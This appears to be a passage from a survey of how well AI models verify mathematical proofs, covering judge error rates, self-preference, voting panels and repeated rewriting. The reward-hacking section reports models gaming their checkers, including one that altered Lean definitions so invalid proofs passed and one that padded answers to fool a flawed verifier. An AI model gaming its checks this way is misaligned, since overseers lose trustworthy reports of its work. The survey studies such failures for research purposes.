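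Chen and colleagues think that a model trained to check notices its own mistakes as it works. They had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions of 1,545 problems, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often than the other models did. Part of the gain may simply come from practice at solving problems, because a model learning to check numerical answers can solve each problem itself and compare. A model can't check a proof this way, because finding its own proof of a theorem doesn't show whether someone else's is valid. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator started from a trained verifier and may have benefited, but no experiment compared it with a generator that started from anything else.

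### When the generator learns to satisfy its verifier

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. A generator can do this without intending to deceive. If the verifier happens to accept one kind of invalid step, reinforcement learning makes that kind of step more common.

Good test scores for the verifier don't rule this out, as Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Suppose a developer has a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on

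(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

randomly chosen proofs with correct labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier is wrong about at most a fraction ε of proofs from the same source. With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, about 1,840 proofs are enough.

The guarantee covers only proofs from the same source as the verifier's training data. When the verifier rejects a step, the generator changes it in response, and the verifier must then judge a new proof that may be unlike anything it was trained on.

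Balcan and colleagues therefore define a trustable verifier, which for most problems accepts no wrong proof from any source. If each problem has only a few correct proofs and the developer has all of them, the same formula gives a sufficient number of training problems. The developer labels every departure from the known proofs as wrong, which requires a finite list of possible steps.

If a problem has many correct proofs and the developer sees only one, chosen at random, the system can use a more cautious method, accepting a proof only when every candidate verifier that fits the training data accepts it. The perfect verifier always fits the data, so no wrong proof can be accepted. But the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, |H|, instead of its logarithm, so a million candidates could require millions of examples. The system may also reject correct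 proofs, because a single remaining candidate can rule one out.

Nobody can list every sentence that might appear in a prose proof, or guarantee that one of the candidates is perfect, so DeepSeekMath-V2 has no such guarantee. Retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs still makes sense, provided the new labels are right.

The clearest measurements of reward hacking come from outside mathematics. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a computer can calculate the true quality of every response. A model had to name the facts that made a set of access rules allow or block a request. When trained with a flawed verifier that checked only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, the model learned to add unnecessary facts, in one case naming eight when only three mattered. The flawed verifier's score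 ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact verifier instead raised the true score to 0.871.

The kind of error a verifier makes can matter more than how often it makes one. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model learned to solve school arithmetic problems. Reversing 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random did no measurable harm, presumably because random errors largely cancel out over many attempts. When the verifier rewarded only the layout of the answer, 97% of answers were well formatted, but two runs achieved only 30% and 16% of the improvement in accuracy. A proof verifier that always misses a certain kind of error is more like the second case, because it pushes training in the same direction every time.

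A stronger verifier helps a model keep improving during training. In the medical experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weak verifier reached its best score on an independent test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong verifier, the model was still improving when training ended.

A model can learn to exploit even a formal checker. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that trained on formal proofs. The grading program checked that the Lean code was valid and that the theorem's statement had not changed, but it let the model alter the surrounding definitions and commands. The model learned to cheat this way, and the cheating largely stopped only after the researchers added a program to detect it and resumed training from an earlier point.

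The main evidence against serious reward hacking in DeepSeekMath-V2 is that mathematicians upheld its contest proofs. The contest problems had known solutions, and the scoring rules required self-contained arguments. A research proof has neither safeguard, so graders would have no reference solution to help them find errors that the model's 64 checks had missed.

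## How accurately do models judge proofs, and are they worse at judging their own?

A verifier that always misses a certain kind of error can mislead a generator in training or a reader who trusts its verdicts. Researchers measure how often a verifier is wrong by comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same proofs. The rate of agreement is a poor measure by itself, because if 71.5% of the proofs in a test are wrong, a program that rejects every proof will agree with the experts 71.5% of the time. The share of wrong proofs the verifier accepts and the share of correct proofs it rejects are more useful.

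### Verdicts on competition proofs

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had five models judge 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 attempts at 30 olympiad-style problems that experts had scored from 0 to 7. Each model also received a correct reference solution. A proof counted as correct if the experts gave it at least 6 points. The two error rates below were calculated from the paper's summary scores.

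| Verifier | Agreement with experts | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 14% | 9% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 11% | 21% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 17% | 7% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 84% | 18% | 11% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 25% | 9% | $0.71 |
| Reject everything | 71.5% | 0% | 100% | $0 |

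Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and did no better. The top four are too close to rank, since a difference of two percentage points is only four proofs. When Grayzel ran the cheap models on all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts 87.3% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 84.2%, which reversed their order. DeepSeek accepted about 10% of the wrong proofs and rejected 19% of the correct ones, while GPT-OSS accepted 18% and rejected 11%. DeepSeek is probably the better choice for someone who plans to build on the accepted proofs, because it accepted fewer wrong ones.

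These error rates are a bigger problem when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and 10 of the proofs are correct. A verifier with Claude Opus 4.7's error rates would accept about 9 of the correct proofs and 16 of the wrong ones, so most of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which a model judged most proofs correctly but every proof it accepted was wrong. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that the weaker GPT-OSS-120B had written for two of the hardest problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, which gave it an accuracy of 85%, but accepted the other seven. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five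 judgments fixed this.

### Single steps and whole proofs

A verdict on a whole proof doesn't show whether the verifier followed the argument. For *Hard2Verify*, 52 annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent contests, and most required a proof. The annotators marked 58% of the steps as correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps. The researchers tested 29 verifiers, including these five.

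| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 80% | 2% |

The weaker verifiers called almost everything correct. GPT-4.1 rejected very few correct steps, but only because it rejected very few steps of any kind.

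GPT-5 accepted 21% of the wrong steps but only 6% of the wrong solutions. A solution fails if the verifier rejects any step, and steps that build on an error also count as wrong, so a wrong solution usually has several steps that the verifier should reject. Failing a solution over a single rejected step also makes false rejections more common for whole solutions, since a correct solution fails if the verifier wrongly rejects one of its steps.

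These figures date from October 2025 and are for models that their makers have since replaced. In 2026, Barkallah and colleagues caught about 90% of the wrong steps in the same test using only a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, though they pooled eight runs.

### University-level proofs

Olympiad problems use little theory, so a verifier that judges olympiad proofs well could still judge university-level proofs badly. *QEDBENCH* covers 272 problems in ten subjects, including analysis and graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training scored them from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and 67.7% of the proofs passed.

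Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. Some of these proofs had a sound structure and one or two subtle but fatal gaps, which are harder to detect than obvious errors.

DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all the proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%, but it gave the wrong verdict on about one proof in five. It passed 39.6% of the faulty proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall pass rate.

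The direction of the errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. The researchers suggest that experts accept a standard contour integral, a common calculation in complex analysis, with some steps unstated, while models penalise the omission. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from recent research papers, similarly reports that its model judge tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that mathematicians would consider insignificant.

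### How the instructions change the verdict

A verifier's error rates also depend on its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues tried several prompts with Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, on 204 contest proofs. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt that required a step-by-step check raised that figure to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

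In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, a version of the same strict prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of a stronger verifier, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, by 27.3 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, and it fell because the model rejected many correct proofs. The researchers suspect that reading a proof step by step can miss how its overall structure resolves an apparent local problem. Strictness probably also helps a lenient verifier and harms one that is already careful, so developers have to test each prompt with the model that will use it.

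The prompt mattered less in *QEDBENCH*, where GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched human experts' scores about equally well under two marking guides. The first guide allowed proofs to assume an expert's background knowledge, and the correlation with the experts' scores was 0.69. The second added a rule to penalise proofs that relied on advanced theorems without deriving them, and the correlation was 0.67. But the experts had graded with the first guide only, so a model that followed the second should have agreed with them less. The small change suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro largely ignored the extra rule, or that the rule affected few proofs. Either way, the result concerns one added rule, so it doesn't contradict the large effect of telling a model to check every step.

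### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A developer can also give the verifier a correct solution to the problem, or a marking scheme that lists how many points each part of the argument is worth. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Five experts with competition experience scored 435 proofs of 145 contest problems on a scale from 0 to 7, and six models tried to predict the scores. The table shows the average error in points for four of the models.

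| Verifier | Problem and proof only | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 scored the worst proofs (0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points higher than it did with more context. Ma and colleagues think a model without this material can't tell how much progress a failed attempt has made. A page of correct calculations may look like most of a solution even when the proof hasn't started on the difficult part.

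Some of the improvement may come from the model using the same conventions as the graders. The experts had used the same marking schemes, though they could depart from them for unusual solutions. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its scores moved away from the experts'. Reasonable schemes can differ on whether a lemma is worth one point or two, and a model can't determine which value the experts chose without being given it.

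This may also explain why marking schemes helped Mahdavi and colleagues so little, since they needed a pass or a fail instead of a score. With Qwen3-30B and an intermediate prompt, adding a scheme raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 22.9% to 24.5%. A scheme assigns credit for partial progress, but a proof can appear to meet every item and still contain a gap. Ma and colleagues' best grader gave too many points to some proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure but had false central claims.

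Reference solutions may matter most for cheaper verifiers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, which gave verifiers no reference, smaller open models were up to about 10 points behind the leading ones. In Grayzel's tests, which provided references, the best cheap models did about as well as Claude and Gemini. References could plausibly explain the difference, because they let a verifier compare two arguments instead of working out the mathematics itself, but the two studies also used different models and different sets of proofs. No reference solution exists for a theorem that nobody has proved before.

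### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier can reject a faulty proof for a reason unrelated to its error. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 rejected 94% of the wrong solutions, but the published averages imply that the first step it objected to was the first wrong step in only 68% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91% and 51%. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since people can reasonably disagree about exactly where an argument goes wrong. But a generator that revises a proof in response to the wrong objection will leave the real error in place. The drop Kong and colleagues saw when they required verifiers to identify the error suggests the same problem.

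Verifiers can also score well on a test by using features unrelated to mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a simple rule for judging proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. It accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used rows of hyphens to separate sections. A small classifier trained on the text of the proofs reached 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

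The same researchers trained Qwen3-30B on human verdicts to find out whether training teaches a verifier mathematics or only what a good proof looks like. The share of the contest proofs it accepted that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested it on solutions to problems with a numerical answer, half of which had the right answer. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The share of right-answer solutions that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%, so it had become much stricter without getting noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues think it had mainly learned to spot missing justifications and other stylistic signs of a bad proof. Those can be real defects, but a polished proof with a false step would not have them.

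Some verifiers seem to favor polished proofs even when experts do not. In *QEDBENCH*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

A verifier may also accept a faulty proof because it has repaired the proof in its own reasoning. For example, if a proof claims that x² is bounded on (0,1) by the extreme value theorem, a model might see that the conclusion is true and overlook the misuse of the theorem. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes GPT-OSS-120B accepting an olympiad proof after supplying a missing part of its case analysis. In other cases, the model repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it.

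The researchers used the habit of repairing proofs to find errors, with a prompt that tells the verifier to try to fix the proof and then reject it if it needed any specific changes. This was one of twelve prompts that a coding agent developed for finding errors. Some asked for general strictness, and others targeted one kind of fault, such as a false lemma. The strictest, which told the model to assume that the proof was wrong, correctly identified the error in 108 of 140 faulty proofs. At least one of the twelve prompts found the error in 137. But the labels for these errors came from GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers checked only 15 by hand. The prompts also led the model to reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

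### What a verifier adds

A verifier with low error rates may still add little to a particular generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. This is the expected improvement in accuracy when the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution.

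Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a

Suppose the solver produces 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong solutions. About 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of about 22 percentage points over the solver's 60%. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of the wrong solutions, it accepts 28 of them, and only about 66% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of about 6 points. If it accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, the gain is zero.

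Verifier gain doesn't account for the extra attempts that false rejects cause. If the first verifier halved both of its acceptance rates, to 45% of correct solutions and 15% of wrong ones, the gain would still be 22 points. But the solver would need an average of three attempts to get a solution accepted, instead of one and a half.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems covering school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense, science and general knowledge. They compared how models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as a larger version of Qwen3), and those of models from other families. To confirm that the formula is useful in practice, they also had 12 models solve problems with each of the 12 in turn as the verifier, allowing up to ten attempts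 per problem. The improvement in accuracy closely followed the formula's prediction.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking solutions from models in other families. Better solvers were no better at improving their own results. When verifying, they accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

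### Why self-checking gained least

One explanation is that models are more likely to accept solutions that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues turned each model's solutions into vectors and measured how similar the solutions were for each pair of models. Verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Among pairs from different model families, the gain was also smaller when the solutions were more similar.

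Another explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models' outputs, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it could find, having it check the solution again helps less. Searching for phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything, but the difference between the families is very large.

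Part of the difference may also come from comparing solvers of different strength. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any verifier, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. A strong model that checks itself is checking a solver with little room to improve, but its average for other families includes many weaker solvers, whose mistakes may also be easier to spot. The averages therefore don't show how much a given solver would gain if an equally capable outside model checked its work instead.

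The nine problem sets mostly had answers that a program could check. A verifier can test such an answer by solving the problem again or, for a Sudoku grid, by reading the rows, columns and boxes, but neither method works for a proof. The conclusion that models gain least from checking their own proofs is therefore an inference from other tasks. It is reasonable, because a model that misunderstands a theorem should have trouble noticing the misunderstanding whether it is checking an answer or a proof, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for proofs.

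### Do models favour their own proofs?

Direct evidence from proofs is mixed. Ma and colleagues had three models each score proofs written by all three, with the reference solution and marking scheme available. The table shows how far, on average, each model's scores were above or below the experts' on the seven-point scale.

| Verifier | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
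|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

All three models made their largest errors, on average, when scoring their own proofs. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 scored their own proofs too high, while o3 scored its own too low. DeepSeek-R1 also overscored Gemini's proofs by almost as much as its own, which suggests that Gemini's proofs look better than they are, even to other models.

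Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble catching its own errors in *Hard2Verify*, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's poor result may therefore be partly due to subtle mistakes as well as bias. It did accept 93% of its own correct steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's.

*QEDBENCH* estimated how much a judge favours proofs from its own model family, after adjusting for the quality of the proof and the judge's general strictness. The effect was negligible, between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence against a general preference for proofs from the same family. A model may still overlook the kinds of error it tends to make, because an average over all proofs could hide that.

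Studies outside proof checking help to separate favouritism from difficulty in judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared apparent self-preference with a baseline from models of similar ability. On the competition problems of MATH500, this removed nearly 99% of the effect, so most of the apparent favouritism was probably difficulty in judging hard problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a clear preference remained in 7 of 11 models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses of equal quality. Eight favoured their own response, nine favoured the other and three showed almost no preference.

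*Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, found that models accepted their own answers more readily than those of other models, and that on average this preference was stronger when the answer was wrong. A general bias toward their own answers can't fully explain that pattern, but it could arise if the same error affects both a model's answer and its check.

The choice of verifier depends on why models misjudge their own proofs. If they only favoured text they recognised as their own, rewriting a proof in another style might be enough for a fair verdict. Starting a new session also helps to some extent, since QED's designers found that models tend to accept their own arguments when they check a proof in the session where they wrote it. But neither measure gives a model knowledge it lacks. A verifier from another family may have that knowledge, but it must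 also be good at finding errors. Claude Sonnet 4 could not reliably find the errors in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it came from a different company.

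## When does another round of checking stop helping?

A developer with only one good verifier can run it several times on the same proof to try to catch errors that earlier readings missed. In a refinement round, a model instead rewrites the proof in response to the verifier's criticism before the verifier reads it again. Repeated checks leave the proof unchanged, so at worst they lead the developer to reject a correct proof, whereas repeated rewriting can replace a correct proof with a wrong one.

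### Several verdicts on one proof

Suppose a wrong proof contains one fatal error. Let c be the share of such errors that every check misses, because the verifier lacks the knowledge to recognise them. For all other errors, let m be the chance that a single check misses the error. If the checks are otherwise independent, k of them all miss it with probability m^k. The chance that an error survives k checks is therefore

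c + (1 − c)m^k

Suppose a proof claims that every continuous function on (0,1) attains a maximum. If a verifier has learned the extreme value theorem incorrectly and applies it to open intervals, more rounds of checking won't catch the error. A second or third round may help when the verifier has learned the theorem correctly but sometimes misreads the interval as closed.

Extra checks also make it more likely that a correct proof will be rejected. If a proof must pass every check to be accepted, and each check independently rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, a correct proof passes k checks with probability 0.95^k. The table uses c = 0.05 and m = 0.3.

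| Number of checks, all of which must pass | Errors that survive | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 19% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 34% |
| 16 | 5.0% | 56% |

The first few checks are useful, but going from eight to sixteen catches almost no more errors and raises the share of correct proofs rejected from a third to more than half. An unfounded complaint could also get a proof with a shared error rejected, but if that is no more likely than for a correct proof, the share of accepted proofs that are correct doesn't rise.

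Nobody can estimate c from the verdicts alone, because sixteen approvals of a correct proof look the same as sixteen approvals of a proof with an error that every check missed. Estimating c requires comparing the verdicts with those of a different and preferably better judge.

### How strict should a panel be?

Moshkov and colleagues made such a comparison for NVIDIA's olympiad system in September 2026. The system uses three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release; a version trained to imitate about 415,000 examples of proofs, revisions and verdicts; and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The last two each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts give it the top score.

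The researchers took 300 proofs from a test run, including all 25 that this panel had accepted, and had a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade each one out of 7. They counted a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks. The published percentages imply that 123 were correct and 177 were wrong.

| Versions giving verdicts | Passes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
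|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation-trained | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| General and imitation-trained | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement- and imitation-trained (the panel NVIDIA used) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| Reinforcement- and imitation-trained | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
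| Reinforcement- and imitation-trained | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Requiring all 16 verdicts to be passes rejected nearly every wrong proof, but it also rejected four out of five correct ones. Allowing two failing verdicts would have accepted about 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones. The sample deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates are useful for comparing the rules but don't represent all the proofs the system wrote.

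The choice of second verifier mattered more than the number of verdicts. On its own, the imitation-trained version accepted eight wrong proofs. Eight verdicts from the reinforcement-trained version eliminated six of them, while eight from the general version eliminated only two. Adding the general version to NVIDIA's panel eliminated two more proofs, both correct.

The panel accepted two proofs that the jury marked down. One lost a single point for a minor fault with quantifiers. The other scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument about permuting columns, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three versions had given this proof the top score all eight times. If each verdict independently had a 30% chance of missing the error, the chance of 24 misses in a row would be less than one in a trillion, so the versions almost certainly shared the error. If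 the jury's models also share an error, a flawed proof would count as correct here, so the panel's true rate of false accepts may be higher than 1.1%.

Rejecting 81% of correct proofs is tolerable in this system because it can still rewrite a rejected proof, or submit it if it finds nothing better. Accepting an incorrect proof, however, ends the search for that problem. A journal that discarded every rejected proof would need a much more lenient rule.

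### Looking for one error at a time

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, also found that the benefit of voting levels off. They collected up to 64 verdicts per solution from one model, and beyond a certain point, extra votes did not help it reject more wrong solutions without also rejecting more correct ones. Their system, OSVerify, uses the extra computation for a different task.

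OSVerify separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real:

1. A model called the proposer reads the whole proof and lists possible errors.
2. The system splits the proof in two, then splits each half again. The proposer examines each piece separately, with the full proof still in view.
3. A second model, the validator, takes one alleged error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each allegation.
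4. The system rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" votes for any one allegation reaches a set threshold.

For the false claim about (0,1), the validator should dismiss a complaint about differentiability and confirm one about the open interval. This division of work, like the automatic labelling for DeepSeekMath-V2, rests on the assumption that confirming an error is easier than finding it. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models failed to find reasoning errors but could often correct them when given their locations.

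They set the threshold so that the system would reject at most 5% of correct solutions, then measured the share of wrong solutions it rejected. They chose weak models to imitate problems that a verifier can't check reliably. These results are for GPT-OSS-120B. Putnam100 contains problems from the Putnam contest, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems from First Proof.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
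|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A result of 0% means that the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything.

These rates determine how many accepted solutions an expert must read to find a correct one. Suppose one solution in ten is correct and the verifier rejects 5% of the correct ones. With the Putnam100 rates, the expert would read about 6.8 accepted solutions for each correct one after voting, and about 3.8 after OSVerify.

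The improvement doesn't come only from using more computation. On FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify rejected more wrong solutions than voting at every token budget the researchers tried, with the same 5% limit on false rejects. The exact percentages deserve some caution, though, because the researchers tuned each threshold on the same solutions they reported results for, which makes both voting and OSVerify look better. FirstProof-Eval also has only 35 correct solutions, so the limit allows only one false reject. When the researchers allowed no false rejects, OSVerify without the trained validator could not reject any wrong solutions on Putnam100.

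Putnam100's correct solutions are official ones, while its wrong solutions came from language models, so a verifier could separate them partly by writing style. The validator's training also included Putnam solutions, and its largest gain was on this test. It gained about four points on FirstProof-Eval, which was not part of its training.

OSVerify also reaches a limit. Most of the benefit of splitting the proof more finely came from the first two levels. Extra votes on an alleged error helped most when no false rejects were allowed. In that setting, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the share of wrong FirstProof-Eval solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%. But more votes can't confirm an error that the proposer never listed. OSVerify had already reached that limit on Hard2Verify, which probably explains why training the validator didn't help there.

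A different proposer can raise the limit. Nie and colleagues gave OSVerify's validator the errors found by Barkallah and colleagues' pseudo-formalization, and the combination rejected 92.6% of Hard2Verify's wrong solutions with no false rejects. With OSVerify's own proposer, the validator had rejected 83.2%.

### The error that twelve checks missed

One striking case is a number theory proof about the Manin constant, a number attached to an elliptic curve. Yuri Manin conjectured more than 50 years ago that this constant always equals 1 or −1 for a standard choice of curve. AI models found the proof, which Chi, Liu and Nie then checked, rewrote and presented in *On the Manin Constant* (2026).

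Zhuoni Chi ran 12 independent checks of a draft, using Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and none reported a mistake. Shurui Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. OSVerify found that the draft wrongly claimed a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers. The claim affected three places in the proof, and OSVerify suggested a fix for them. A later run of OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra found nothing further.

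Either a shared blind spot or chance could explain the result of the 12 checks. An error that each check misses 90% of the time has a 28% chance of surviving 12 independent checks. Telling these explanations apart would require running both methods many more times on the same draft. The case still suggests that the procedure mattered, because OSVerify succeeded with the older model.

Chi and colleagues caught a larger failure themselves. On the first attempt, the models reported a proof of the conjecture, but they had proved only a weaker statement.

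Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the corrections. OSVerify also served as the verifier in a search that settled three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory with other fields. It accepted the final proofs, which experts then confirmed. These cases show that the system can find real errors without rejecting every research proof, but Nie and colleagues do not say how many of the errors it reported were false alarms.

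Liu co-authored both the OSVerify paper and the Manin constant paper and wrote *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, which presents the same cases, so none of this evidence comes from an outside evaluator. The accounts also differ slightly on which models ran the 12 checks, since the notes add Claude Fable 5.1 to the list.

### What rewriting does to a pool of proofs

OSVerify found a fault in the repaired research proof after three reviews had found no faults. According to the notes, it had also found a major error in the first draft, which Codex had reviewed. A refinement round can fix one fault while leaving another in place or introducing a new one.

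To see how this affects a large collection of proofs, let Q be the share that are correct, and suppose a model rewrites all of them. Let α be the repair rate, the chance that rewriting makes a wrong proof correct. Let β be the damage rate, the chance that rewriting makes a correct proof wrong. After one round, the correct proofs are those that were correct and stayed so, plus those that the model repaired:

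Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

The share stops changing when repairs balance damage, which means that (1 − Q)α = Qβ. Solving for Q gives

Q = α/(α + β)

Suppose each round of checking fixes 20% of the wrong proofs (α = 0.2) and breaks 5% of the correct ones (β = 0.05). The share of correct proofs then moves toward 80%, rising if it starts below that level and falling if it starts above. A pool that starts at 50% correct rises to 57.5% after one round and 63.1% after two, while a pool that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 85.6%.

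Rewriting only the proofs that a verifier rejects can reduce the damage. Suppose the verifier rejects 70% of wrong proofs and 10% of correct ones, and judges every proof afresh in each round. The effective repair rate falls by 30%, to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, but the effective damage rate falls by 90%, to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The limit rises to about 97%, so the pool that starts at 90% now improves. The limit would be lower if the verifier always accepted certain wrong proofs, because the model would never get to repair them.

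The formula fits the disappointing early results on self-correction. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without reliable outside feedback often failed to recognise their mistakes and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. The same year, Kaya Stechly and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions to graph-colouring puzzles than at finding them, so having it criticise its own attempts helped little. A verifier that barely distinguishes right from wrong flags correct answers for revision, which may make them wrong, about as often as it flags incorrect ones.

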